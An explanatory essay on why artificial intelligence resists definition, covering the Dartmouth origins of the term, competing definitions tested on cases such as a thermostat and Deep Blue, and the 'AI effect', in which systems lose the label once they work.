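# Why defining artificial intelligence is hard: how systems and fields gain and lose the AI label

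## What did the term "artificial intelligence" first cover?

Artificial intelligence, or AI, is a research field that took shape in the United States in the 1950s, mostly within what became computer science. People also use the name for the field's long-term aim of building machines that can do what human intelligence does, for the programs the research has produced, and for products that companies want to sell. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Someone who hears "AI" today probably thinks of a chatbot. A computer scientist in 1985 would more likely have thought of a program that applied rules taken from a medical specialist, and one in 1965 of a program that proved theorems in logic. These programs work in very different ways. Whether a program counts as AI has depended on whom you ask and when, and the answer affects official statistics, laws and the dispute over whether AI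 is dangerous.

### Thinking machines before the name

In the first popular book on computers, *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*, the former insurance executive Edmund Berkeley (1949) argued that machines could already think. He reasoned that, because nobody could yet watch a brain closely enough to see what thinking is, we have to define it by the behaviour we call thinking. By this definition, a person thinks when adding 12 and 8, choosing a road after reading a signpost at a fork, or finding an address on a map of Kalamazoo. Machines could do all of this too. The calculator at Harvard added two 23-digit numbers in three tenths of a second. A machine from Bell Laboratories could check whether a number was bigger than 3 and choose its next process accordingly, and it could have searched a stored list of Kalamazoo's city blocks.

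Berkeley defined a "mechanical brain" as a machine that handles information, moves it from one of its parts to another without human help, and has "flexible control over the sequence of its operations". Every programmable computer meets this definition, and so do much simpler machines such as Simon, a thinking machine that Berkeley gave instructions for building at home from two light bulbs, some switching relays and two paper tape readers. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh describes these instructions in *Conjoined Twins*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM.

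The bar was this low because of an idea then current in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, whose best-known figure was the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had argued that nerve cells work as on-off switches. If that is right, a brain and a computer do the same kind of thing and differ only in complexity.

### The Dartmouth proposal

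The field got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a request dated August 31, 1955. It sought funding for ten men to spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The four proposers were John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had founded information theory. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500.

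"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. It therefore aimed to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, improve themselves, and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

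Seven topics came next:

- automatic computers, where the authors thought the main obstacle was our inability to write good enough programs, more than any lack of speed or memory
- how to program a computer to use a language
- "neuron nets", or how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts
- the theory of the size of a calculation, meaning how to measure whether a method is efficient or merely tries every possible answer
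- self-improvement
- abstractions, and how a machine might form them from sensory and other data
- randomness and creativity, with the guess that creative thinking differs from dull competent thinking by some well-guided randomness

The topics on the list are varied. The fourth is a general question about computing, and researchers had already worked on the third for years. Neither the conjecture nor the list defines intelligence. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this to the document's practical purpose, which was to secure funding, and adds that early researchers worked instead on particular abilities, such as reasoning or language use. Without a shared account of intelligence as a whole, each group judged its progress by its own standard.

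### Why that name

In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a memoir he wrote from memory, McCarthy vaguely recollected having seen or heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" before. He may well have, since it had already appeared in print. The etymological entry *artificial intelligence / AI* cites a 1951 novella by Edmond Hamilton in which a robot's "artificial intelligence" equals human intelligence. The Folger Shakespeare Library holds a 1588 book in which the two words appear together, surely in a sense unrelated to computers.

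McCarthy's reasons for choosing the term are better documented, though only from later recollections. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title. McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian. Most were about the mathematics of automata in the narrow sense, with little on language or games, the subjects that interested him. He blamed the title, so for the summer project, he wrote, "I wanted to nail the flag to the mast."

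A year later, in McCarthy (1988), *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, he said he had also chosen the name to avoid being associated with cybernetics. He thought cybernetics was wrong to concentrate on analog feedback, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. The two reasons are compatible, but the second may overstate how separate the work was from cybernetics in 1955. The proposal never mentions cybernetics, and three of the four people who wrote it described their own work on nerve nets or learning machines, which were cybernetic subjects. The new name first identified a group of people and their ambition, and only later a distinct method.

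The guests at Dartmouth did not simply accept the name either. Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, reproduces two standard histories on this point, by Margaret Boden and Pamela McCorduck. The other candidates included cybernetics, automata studies, machine intelligence and "complex information processing". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred the last and kept using it for some years. Together with Clifford Shaw, they had brought to Dartmouth one of the few AI programs that already gave results. The name that won described something nobody had yet built, and Minsky himself found it odd. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes his remark that "we don't usually name fields for their aspirations".

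### A narrower claim

The Dartmouth proposal set a far higher bar for thinking machines than Berkeley's book did. Berkeley thought such machines were already at work in Massachusetts and Maryland, but the Dartmouth group treated them as something yet to be built. This implied that the computers of 1955, which were used for ballistics and accounting, did not think. Haigh calls this a retreat. He says the founders of AI were the first to insist that only learning, forming concepts, handling language and being creative, all of them hard to program, should count as thought.

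Simon is the clearest case. He had first learned about computers from Berkeley's book, and had built a mail-order kit sold as a "genuine brain machine". Yet Haigh reports that Simon considered a computer to be thinking when it proved a theorem, but not when it solved a differential equation numerically or processed a payroll. Around the turn of 1956, he told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. They had designed the Logic Theorist, a program to prove theorems in logic.

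"Retreat" fairly describes what people claimed for existing machines, but the claim for future machines grew enormously, since Berkeley never needed a computer to master every feature of intelligence. The founders also drew an odd line around the subject. Payroll clerks and people who solve equations by hand use their minds, but their work fell outside AI because machines could already do it. The proposal's phrase, problems *now* reserved for humans, ties the subject to a date. As Haigh points out, if AI means getting computers to do what existing methods cannot, its territory shrinks whenever ordinary methods improve.

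### Four things the word names

Much confusion about AI comes from sliding between four uses of the word, all of which go back to the first decade or so.

The term "artificial intelligence" refers to the goal of making machines that can do what intelligence does. It also refers to a research field with its own departments, conferences and prizes, and to a set of techniques and the products built with them, as when a firm says that its software "uses AI". The term is also a brand that people attach to their work or remove from it, depending on how much money and attention it will bring them.

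Two similar algorithms show that technique alone did not decide what counted as AI. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute published A\*, an algorithm for finding a good route, because their robot Shakey needed to plan its way around. Edsger Dijkstra, who had no connection to AI, had earlier published a closely related algorithm for the same job. A\* came from people in the field who were working towards its goal, and its inventors became prominent in AI. Haigh concludes that whether work counted as AI could depend more on branding, institutions and accidents of history than on any link to cognition.

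Other writers divide the term's meanings differently. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give two: a research programme to create computer-based agents that show complex behaviour and can reach goals, and the set of methods that the programme uses, from logic programming to machine learning. Many people use those methods outside the programme, and Erler and Müller think the term is shifting towards this second, broader sense. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, gives three: a science, a technology, and a "sociotechnical imaginary", meaning a shared picture of the future that interested groups use to steer decisions. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from its first use.

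The seven Dartmouth topics show that Bender is right about techniques, and McCarthy's story about the flag supports her point about marketing. But a name that attracts funders can still describe a real aim, and the Dartmouth conjecture gave the seven topics something in common.

The aim had two versions, which people still mix up. One was to understand the human mind by building models of it, and the other was to get difficult things done by whatever means work. Correa da Silva reads the Dartmouth plan in the first way, as a study of intelligent behaviour to be checked against living creatures, and infers that a machine surpassing those creatures would have defeated the purpose. McCarthy remembered the plan in the second way, writing that his group considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks, and that only Newell and Simon actually studied it. The plan's 1955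 text is closer to McCarthy's memory, since it lists self-improvement among the things a truly intelligent machine would probably do and sets no limit at the human level.

### The main approaches

In *symbolic AI*, programs reason by manipulating explicit symbols and rules written by people. The Logic Theorist, for example, stores logical statements as strings of symbols. It applies rules of inference to each statement to find the possible next steps, and these lead to further steps, forming a branching tree. The tree soon grows too large to search in full, so the program uses rules of thumb, or heuristics, to drop branches that look unpromising. Later, *expert systems* applied many if-then rules taken from human specialists.

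A *neural network* consists of many simple connected units and contains no such rules. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s did this in hardware, with a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Researchers also call the approach connectionism. *Deep learning* is its modern form, with many layers of units between input and output. A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

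*Machine learning* covers any method by which a program fits its behaviour to data instead of following rules written by hand. Training a neural network is one such method, but many others don't use artificial neurons. The idea is as old as the field. At the time of the Dartmouth meeting, Arthur Samuel of IBM was already reporting on a program that learned checkers.

*Statistics* is older than all of these. Statisticians draw conclusions from samples and work out how far to trust them, and much of machine learning uses their mathematics. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been the right name for AI all along. That description is defensible for most current systems, but Haigh replies in *Between the Booms*, a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, that it is wrong as history because the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to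 the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability.

### What "AI" has mostly meant

The *AI winters* were periods between the booms when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply. Bender attributes them to researchers who promised too much and funders who noticed, and cites critical reports in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973. The dates are disputed. Erler and Müller put a single winter at roughly 1975 to 1995. Haigh doubts that the 1970s were a winter for the field as a whole. According to the podcast network TWiT's summary of his research, the elite laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost easy government money while memberships and conference attendance grew. The later slump is harder to doubt. According to Haigh's figures, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. Some company teams continued the same work under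 other names.

The periods below are approximate, and in each, people worked on things that the term did not then cover. For instance, neural networks were prominent in the research literature into the early 1960s, before symbolic work overtook them. The last change is partly in how the public uses the term. Haigh observed in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), also in Communications of the ACM, that anyone at his university who mentioned AI almost certainly meant systems that generate text or images.

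| Period | What "AI" mostly meant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to the 1970s | Symbolic reasoning and search | The Logic Theorist |
| The 1980s | Expert systems | Programs applying specialists' if-then rules |
| About 1990 to 2010 | The low years: a name that many avoided, while probabilistic methods spread | Speech recognition, often sold without the AI label |
| The 2010s | Deep learning, at first promoted mainly as machine learning | AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 |
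| Since late 2022 | Large language models, and now agents, which use such models to carry out tasks of many steps | ChatGPT |

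## Why does no definition pick out the right systems?

The Dartmouth proposal left intelligence undefined, and researchers have since offered hundreds of definitions, which serve different purposes. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang separates a dictionary definition, which describes how people already use a word, from a working definition, which sets out what a researcher intends to build. Wang thinks AI has a fairly clear dictionary definition, which is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal reviewer can use that to decide whether a paper belongs in the journal, but it doesn't explain why one program counts as AI and another does not.

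Five systems make a good test of the definitions that do offer a reason:

- a thermostat that switches the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees
- a pocket calculator
- Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997
- a credit score from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here turns a weighted sum of facts about a borrower into a probability of repayment
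- a large language model whose weights stay fixed after training

Most people today would probably say that the chess computer and the language model are AI and that the thermostat and the calculator are not. They disagree about the credit score.

### Thinking or acting, like humans or rationally

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig open the field's standard textbook with a grid that sorts definitions of AI into four kinds. The definitions differ in whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and in whether they measure success by resemblance to people or by an ideal standard called rationality.

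A program *thinks like a human* if it goes through the same steps as a person. Newell and Simon applied this standard to their later program, the General Problem Solver. They wanted more than correct solutions, so they compared the program's reasoning steps with those of people working on the same problems.

A program *acts like a human* if it passes the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the questioner cannot tell which is which. As Wang points out, Turing offered this only as a sufficient condition, and granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail. The test also rewards the wrong things, since a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. People can fail too. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter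 (2007), describes a judge who mistook a human contestant for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

A program *thinks rationally* if it draws correct conclusions from its premises, an ideal that goes back to Aristotle's logic. But we are rarely certain of our premises, and correct reasoning alone does not produce action. People can also act sensibly without inferring anything, as when they snatch a hand from a hot stove.

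Russell and Norvig prefer the fourth kind, in which a program *acts rationally*. Their second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, such as motors or a screen. A rational agent always chooses the action expected to score best on some performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designer built in.

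This definition is clear and general, but it also fits a thermostat, which has a sensor, a switch and a target temperature. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's teaching slides based on the book, lists thermostats as agents beside humans and robots. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another textbook, counts everything from a thermostat to society itself. Russell and Norvig write that one could even view a calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after receiving "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They use the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They place AI at what they consider the most interesting end of a spectrum, where machines have a lot of computing power and face non-trivial decisions. This is a reasonable description of a field, but readers must decide for themselves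 where the interesting end begins.

Requiring an agent to learn does not reliably exclude simple devices. Russell and Norvig say that a rational agent should learn from what it perceives, and give the sphex wasp as a creature that does not. The wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to drag the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and will do so dozens of times. A thermostat does not learn either, but Russell and Norvig make a sensible exception for agents whose surroundings are completely known in advance, and this exception also covers the calculator.

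Dictionaries and encyclopedias mostly define AI by comparing machines with people. Verdicchio's *Marking the lines of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a definition from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which refers to systems with the "intellectual processes characteristic of humans". The computer scientist Wolfgang Ertel objects that memorising long texts and adding up numbers are intellectual processes of humans, so every computer would count as AI. He prefers a definition that mentions only what people still do better than machines, but that definition also has problems.

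### Lists of techniques

One can also define AI by its methods instead of by intelligence. Wang observes that people outside the field usually identify AI by the techniques that have grown out of it, which at different times have included theorem proving, heuristic search, expert systems, neural networks, data mining and deep learning. Anyone who knows how a program works can check it against such a list. Deep Blue qualifies because it uses search, while the thermostat uses none of the listed techniques.

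The list itself is harder to justify. In *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence*, Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020) list 14 characteristic methods of AI, machine learning and statistics, from expert systems to logistic regression. They looked for a common theory from which to derive the AI methods, as physicists can derive much of mechanics from a single formalism. They found none, because researchers had introduced each method separately.

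Emmert-Streib and colleagues then tried to distinguish the three fields by the kind of question each method addresses. Traditionally, AI methods were used for complex questions, machine learning for data with very many variables, and statistics for simple, well-specified questions. But neural networks, the most successful AI method, do not fit this pattern. In their view, these networks answer simple questions, such as which class an image belongs to, using data with very many variables, and modern extensions of the other methods do the same. So a list of techniques reflects what people called AI when the list was written, and one from 1985 might well have left out neural networks.

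### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for people, dogs, robots and programs. They examined more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range ...". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

In their model an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example the environment tosses two coins and the agent has to guess the number of heads, winning a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a better agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this form.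 The agent's intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1
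- V, with its two labels, is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score, which they call universal intelligence

The sum runs over infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, halving it for each extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Since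 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, a measure of intelligence should reward agents that expect simple patterns.

Deep Blue scores poorly on this scale. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and picks the best action nine times out of ten. They accept this result because they set out to measure general ability. They note that Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if the rules of chess had changed, while Deep Blue would have been useless until people reprogrammed it.

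A more basic problem with using the measure to decide what counts as AI is that its formula has no cut-off. The thermostat has a score, and even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, because some environments reward any action.

The scores also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no regularities, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. This is a good defence of the measure as theory. A harder problem, which they also admit, is that the ranking of two agents can depend on which universal computer is used to measure program length. They expected the effect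 to be minor for highly capable agents, but had no elegant solution.

### Wang's adaptation

Wang calls an information-processing system intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings while working with "insufficient knowledge and resources". This phrase covers three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to manage limited speed and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. And it is open, so others may tell it anything or ask it to do anything.

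In Wang's sense, a system adapts if it uses its own past experience to try to predict the future and allocate its limited resources accordingly, whether or not it succeeds. Evolution does not count because it changes species rather than individuals.

The opposite of intelligence is then a fixed ability, which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. In ordinary programming, a person specifies which output should follow each input, finds a procedure that produces it, and has the machine repeat that procedure. A sorting program written this way may sort perfectly, and may well sort better than an intelligent system, without having any intelligence.

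Legg and Hutter openly disagree with Wang about whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on resources. They call such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real system has these limits, a definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, they argue, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human learning ability would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

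Wang answers that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people do not consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility and picking the best. Yet AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, works roughly this way and has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's scale. Both sides have a point, because Legg and Hutter measure what an agent achieves regardless of how, while Wang's definition is about how it does so. Wang accepts this, and says only that their definition differs from his.

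In one of the replies to Wang published in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) thought that success at tasks should play a slightly larger part in his definition. Their objection is reasonable, since a system that keeps adjusting and keeps failing would satisfy Wang's wording. Another version of the definition, in Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, does mention achieving goals.

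Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, argues that Wang's definition fails one of Wang's own criteria. Wang asks that a good definition be close to common usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Stone finds Wang's definition inexact because readers can understand it only after two and a half pages of explanation. Stone is happy for it to guide Wang's research and objects only to its use as the definition for everybody. For the field as a whole, Stone prefers a broad description from a 2016 report, in which AI is a science and a set of technologies inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act, though usually working quite differently. That description would include nearly everyone who wants to belong to the field, but it settles few hard cases, and whether a credit score is AI, for example, would depend on what its inventors had in mind.

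### The five cases compared

| Definition | Thermostat | Calculator | Deep Blue | Credit score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks like a human | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Acts like a human | No | No | No | No | Yes, in text |
| Thinks rationally | No | Yes, in arithmetic | Yes, in chess | Yes, in a narrow sense | Unreliably |
| Acts rationally | Yes | Yes, trivially | Yes | Yes, if it decides the loan | Depends on the goal |
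| Is on a list of techniques | No | No | Yes | Depends on the list | Yes |
| Universal intelligence | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Probably higher, but nobody can compute it |
| Adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources | No | No | No | No, once fitted | Disputed |

The two rational definitions include the calculator, and the one based on acting rationally also includes the thermostat. The two human definitions exclude Deep Blue, one of the most famous AI projects of its century, because it neither plays chess the way people do nor holds a conversation. Deep Blue also fails Wang's definition because it follows a fixed procedure, and it scores badly on Legg and Hutter's scale because it does only one thing. Only the list of techniques matches common usage, because its authors copied it from there.

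One could argue either way about whether the language model meets Wang's definition. It learns during training, and its weights then stay fixed. Wang describes this arrangement, in which a learning algorithm produces a finished model, as a restricted version of human learning. By that reasoning, the finished model has a fixed ability, like the sorting program. But it also uses what a user told it earlier in a conversation, and people may send it almost any request in any order.

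### Why every definition misses

AI is hard to define partly because people disagree about what intelligence is. Verdicchio contrasts McCarthy, who defined it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, with the psychologist Howard Gardner, who counted eight kinds, including musical and interpersonal intelligence. If Gardner is right, McCarthy's field may study only one of those eight kinds.

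Researchers disagree even about intelligence tests for people. Legg and Hutter say standard tests all measure roughly the same thing and predict academic performance well. Bender regards human intelligence as an ill-defined concept with roots in race science, and rejects the idea that one number can represent a person's abilities.

The same disagreement leads people to judge the same machines in opposite ways, and Nguyen collects several examples. Researchers who investigated GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, thought it could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that language models understand language as people do, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that current systems are not as smart as a house cat. Other critics see little reason to expect intelligence from such models because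 they use their huge number of weights so inefficiently. Nguyen thinks these people are judging different things, such as performance, reasoning and efficiency, and that using a separate word for each would make the debate clearer.

Separate words would remove confusion, but perhaps not the whole disagreement. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as art and democracy, which people argue about endlessly without misusing the words. People use such a word to praise an achievement that has several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different orders. The achievement can also change in ways that nobody foresees. Everyone involved appeals to a shared model, and each side knows that others use the word differently. For instance, one democrat cares most about elections, and another about the equality of citizens. If we gave each idea a separate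 word, they would still argue about which idea deserved the name "democracy".

"Intelligence" fits this account well, with the human mind as the shared model. "Artificial intelligence" fits it less well. The term is often used as praise, but researchers avoided it during the AI winters, and protesters now paint it on walls as an insult. Many arguments about whether a product is "really AI" are also misunderstandings that end once each side says what it means.

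In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix (2026) call AI a *thick normative concept*. Philosophers use "thick" for words such as "cruel" or "brave" that both describe and evaluate. Calling a system AI can give it prestige, or suggest that it has authority or a will of its own, even when the label conveys hardly anything about how the system works.

Luccioni and LaCroix also distinguish three ways in which the term is indeterminate:

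- *Referential indeterminacy* means that the word does not consistently pick out one class of things. In a single discussion it may refer to a method, then to a product, then to the data centres that run it, and then to a machine that nobody has built.
- *Conceptual indeterminacy* means that there are no agreed conditions that something must meet to count as AI.
- *Ontological indeterminacy* means that the things we call AI may have no common nature that would make them one kind of technology.

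Whether the things in a category share an underlying nature is a separate question from whether people know what makes something a member. Gold was one kind of substance during the thousands of years when people had no correct account of what makes something gold, and chemists eventually found out what its atoms have in common. Gardeners know well enough what counts as a weed, but no botanist will ever discover what all weeds share.

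If AI is like gold, a better theory of intelligence could one day settle its boundary, but no discovery will if it is like weeds. Emmert-Streib and colleagues failed to find a common framework for AI methods, which supports the comparison with weeds. So does Wang's conclusion that the main approaches to AI are really different research fields that share a name "for historical reasons". Wang still hopes to find a common principle, but it would be a principle of intelligence, and much of what we now call AI would fall outside it.

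### One technology or many?

Bender argues most forcefully that "AI", like "weeds", groups together different kinds of things. The label covers programs that predict the shape of a protein, choose moves in Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of the same face and generate text. These are separate systems, and even those with similar components are "all purpose-built". Calling them all AI, Bender argues, suggests that a single technology does all of this, and therefore that something exists that can learn flexibly.

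This was a fair description of the field for most of its history, but it no longer fits the best-known systems. A single language model can translate between many languages, write programs, summarise a contract and solve research-level problems in mathematics.

Bender distinguishes three senses of "generalization". In the first, a system generalises if it works on data that its developers did not use. In the second, one type of algorithm can learn many tasks, though each trained system is good at only one. In the third, which Bender thinks researchers are wrong to pursue, a system would learn as flexibly as a person. A single trained language model can now do many tasks, which goes beyond the second sense, whether or not language models ever reach the third.

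Bender replies that a language model represents which words tend to follow which, that people read "reasoning" into its output, and that claims about its capabilities extrapolate from a limited number of tests. That may be right about what goes on inside the model. But it would not show that every system is purpose-built, because a reader can check a translation or a proof without settling whether the program understood it.

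The warning about extrapolation is stronger. Nguyen describes the abilities of these models as jagged. Models that handle advanced mathematics have also wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and a simple reversal of word order can cause them to make mistakes. Success at one task is therefore weaker evidence of success at the next than it would be for a person. The warning also still applies to the other systems on Bender's list. A face-matching program from 2014 and a protein predictor from 2021 are different programs from any chatbot, so we can't infer anything about them from a chatbot's breadth.

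### Managing without a definition

Many scientists would say that the lack of an agreed definition doesn't matter much. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, and biology does well. Wang concedes that the boundaries of physics, chemistry and biology formed gradually. Stone goes further and thinks AI benefits from having several working definitions at once, because each directs attention to a different feature of intelligence. AI's history supports Stone. By Nguyen's account, the field has reached extraordinary capabilities without settling its basic concepts, mainly through experiments and performance on benchmarks.

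The comparison with physics slightly understates the problem in AI, though. Physicists may disagree about where their subject ends, but they agree about what mass and charge are. In AI, the central term is itself unsettled, and Nguyen notes that people keep revising it in response to new machines. One consequence is that the results of different research programmes may not combine into a shared body of knowledge.

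The lack of a definition does not harm most technical work. A team that wants a program to transcribe speech with fewer mistakes can test it on recordings and count the mistakes, whether or not the program qualifies as AI.

But a boundary is necessary for anyone who has to sort cases, such as an official who counts the firms that use AI or a legislator whose rule applies to all AI and to nothing else. The boundary they choose will decide the result. Stone advises policymakers to avoid needing one by writing rules for particular technologies in particular sectors.

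A boundary also matters when people apply a conclusion about one system to another. Luccioni and LaCroix warn that a claim about one system called AI does not necessarily hold for the next. Suppose an investigator finds that a bank's credit score treats some groups of borrowers unfairly. To argue from this that a chatbot will also be unfair, the investigator has to name something the two share, such as training on records of past human decisions, and show that it causes the unfairness in both.

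## Why do systems stop being called AI once they work?

Chess was one of AI's great goals, and in 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that AI would produce a world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later, in 1997. On its web pages about the match, IBM stated that Deep Blue did not use AI, according to Sweeney (2003) in *That's AI?*, a critique of the field.

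Researchers use the term *AI effect* for the tendency to stop calling a task or system AI once machines do the task well. The effect has several causes, only some of which involve prejudice against machines.

### The history of the saying

The best-known complaint about the effect is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", which books usually credit to John McCarthy on thin evidence. In *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2024) could trace the line no further back than October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer attributed it to McCarthy after his death. Books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman repeat the attribution, but all three rely on the same 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. McCarthy may well have said it, but nobody has shown when.

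The idea is at least forty years older. In 1971 Donald Michie credited it to Bertram Raphael, one of the three inventors of the A\* route-finding algorithm. In Raphael's version, AI is a collective name for the problems that people "do not yet know how to solve properly by computer".

Two more versions date from 1979. Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied, "that's not thinking". Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which people now call Tesler's theorem. Kasparov repeated it in 2017 as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

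In the 1980s, it was a standing joke that systems stop being AI once they work. O'Toole found "If it's useful, it isn't AI" from May 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" from that September, and "If it works, it isn't AI" from 1984, all anonymous. Roger Schank and Larry Hunter made the point seriously in 1985, writing that an AI idea turned into a useful system in some sense stops being AI, and Severo Ornstein wrote that thoroughly solved problems become "just another computer program". The AI winters can't fully explain the effect, because companies were eager to sell things as AI during the expert systems boom of those years. Researchers did, however, avoid the label when it hurt their funding.

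The versions sound alike but make different claims. Raphael's is about which problems a research field works on, McCorduck's critics were talking about whether a machine thinks, and Kasparov's is about intelligence itself. These claims are easy to confuse. Surgeons stop researching an operation once they have perfected it, but nobody concludes that it is no longer surgery.

### Definitions that guarantee it

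Under some definitions of AI, systems necessarily lose the label once they work. Elaine Rich opened a 1983 textbook by defining AI as research into getting computers to do things "at which, at the moment, people are better", as quoted in *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). Thomas Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM has "machines are better" instead, presumably a misprint, since that would make AI the study of what computers already do well. Rich's definition avoids the philosophical disputes over both "artificial" and "intelligence", as she intended. Wolfgang Ertel prefers this kind of definition to the encyclopedia's.

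Haigh's observation that AI's territory shrinks whenever conventional methods improve can be written as a small model. Let H be the set of tasks that people can do by thinking, and C(t) the set of tasks that conventional computing methods can do at time t. If AI means getting computers to do the rest, then

$$\mathrm{AI}(t) = H \setminus C(t)$$

which is the set of tasks in H that are not in C(t). Computing methods are rarely forgotten once somebody has published them, so C(t) grows. Any task that conventional methods cannot do in 2000 was also beyond them in 1950, so every task in AI(2000) was already in AI(1950), and the set can only lose members.

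Suppose H contains four tasks: adding long numbers, factorising polynomials, playing chess and translating novels. In 1950, conventional methods can do only the addition, so the other three tasks count as AI. By 2000, conventional methods can also factorise polynomials and play chess, so only translation still counts as AI. Two tasks have stopped being AI, although nobody has changed their mind about what intelligence is or treated a machine unfairly.

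The model doesn't specify when a method that AI researchers invented becomes conventional. Rich's definition avoids this question because it doesn't mention methods. A task leaves AI as soon as machines do it better than people, however they do it. By this definition, the board game Go left AI within a year or two of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the world's top players. In Haigh's version, Go remains part of AI until people regard AlphaGo's neural networks as ordinary computing.

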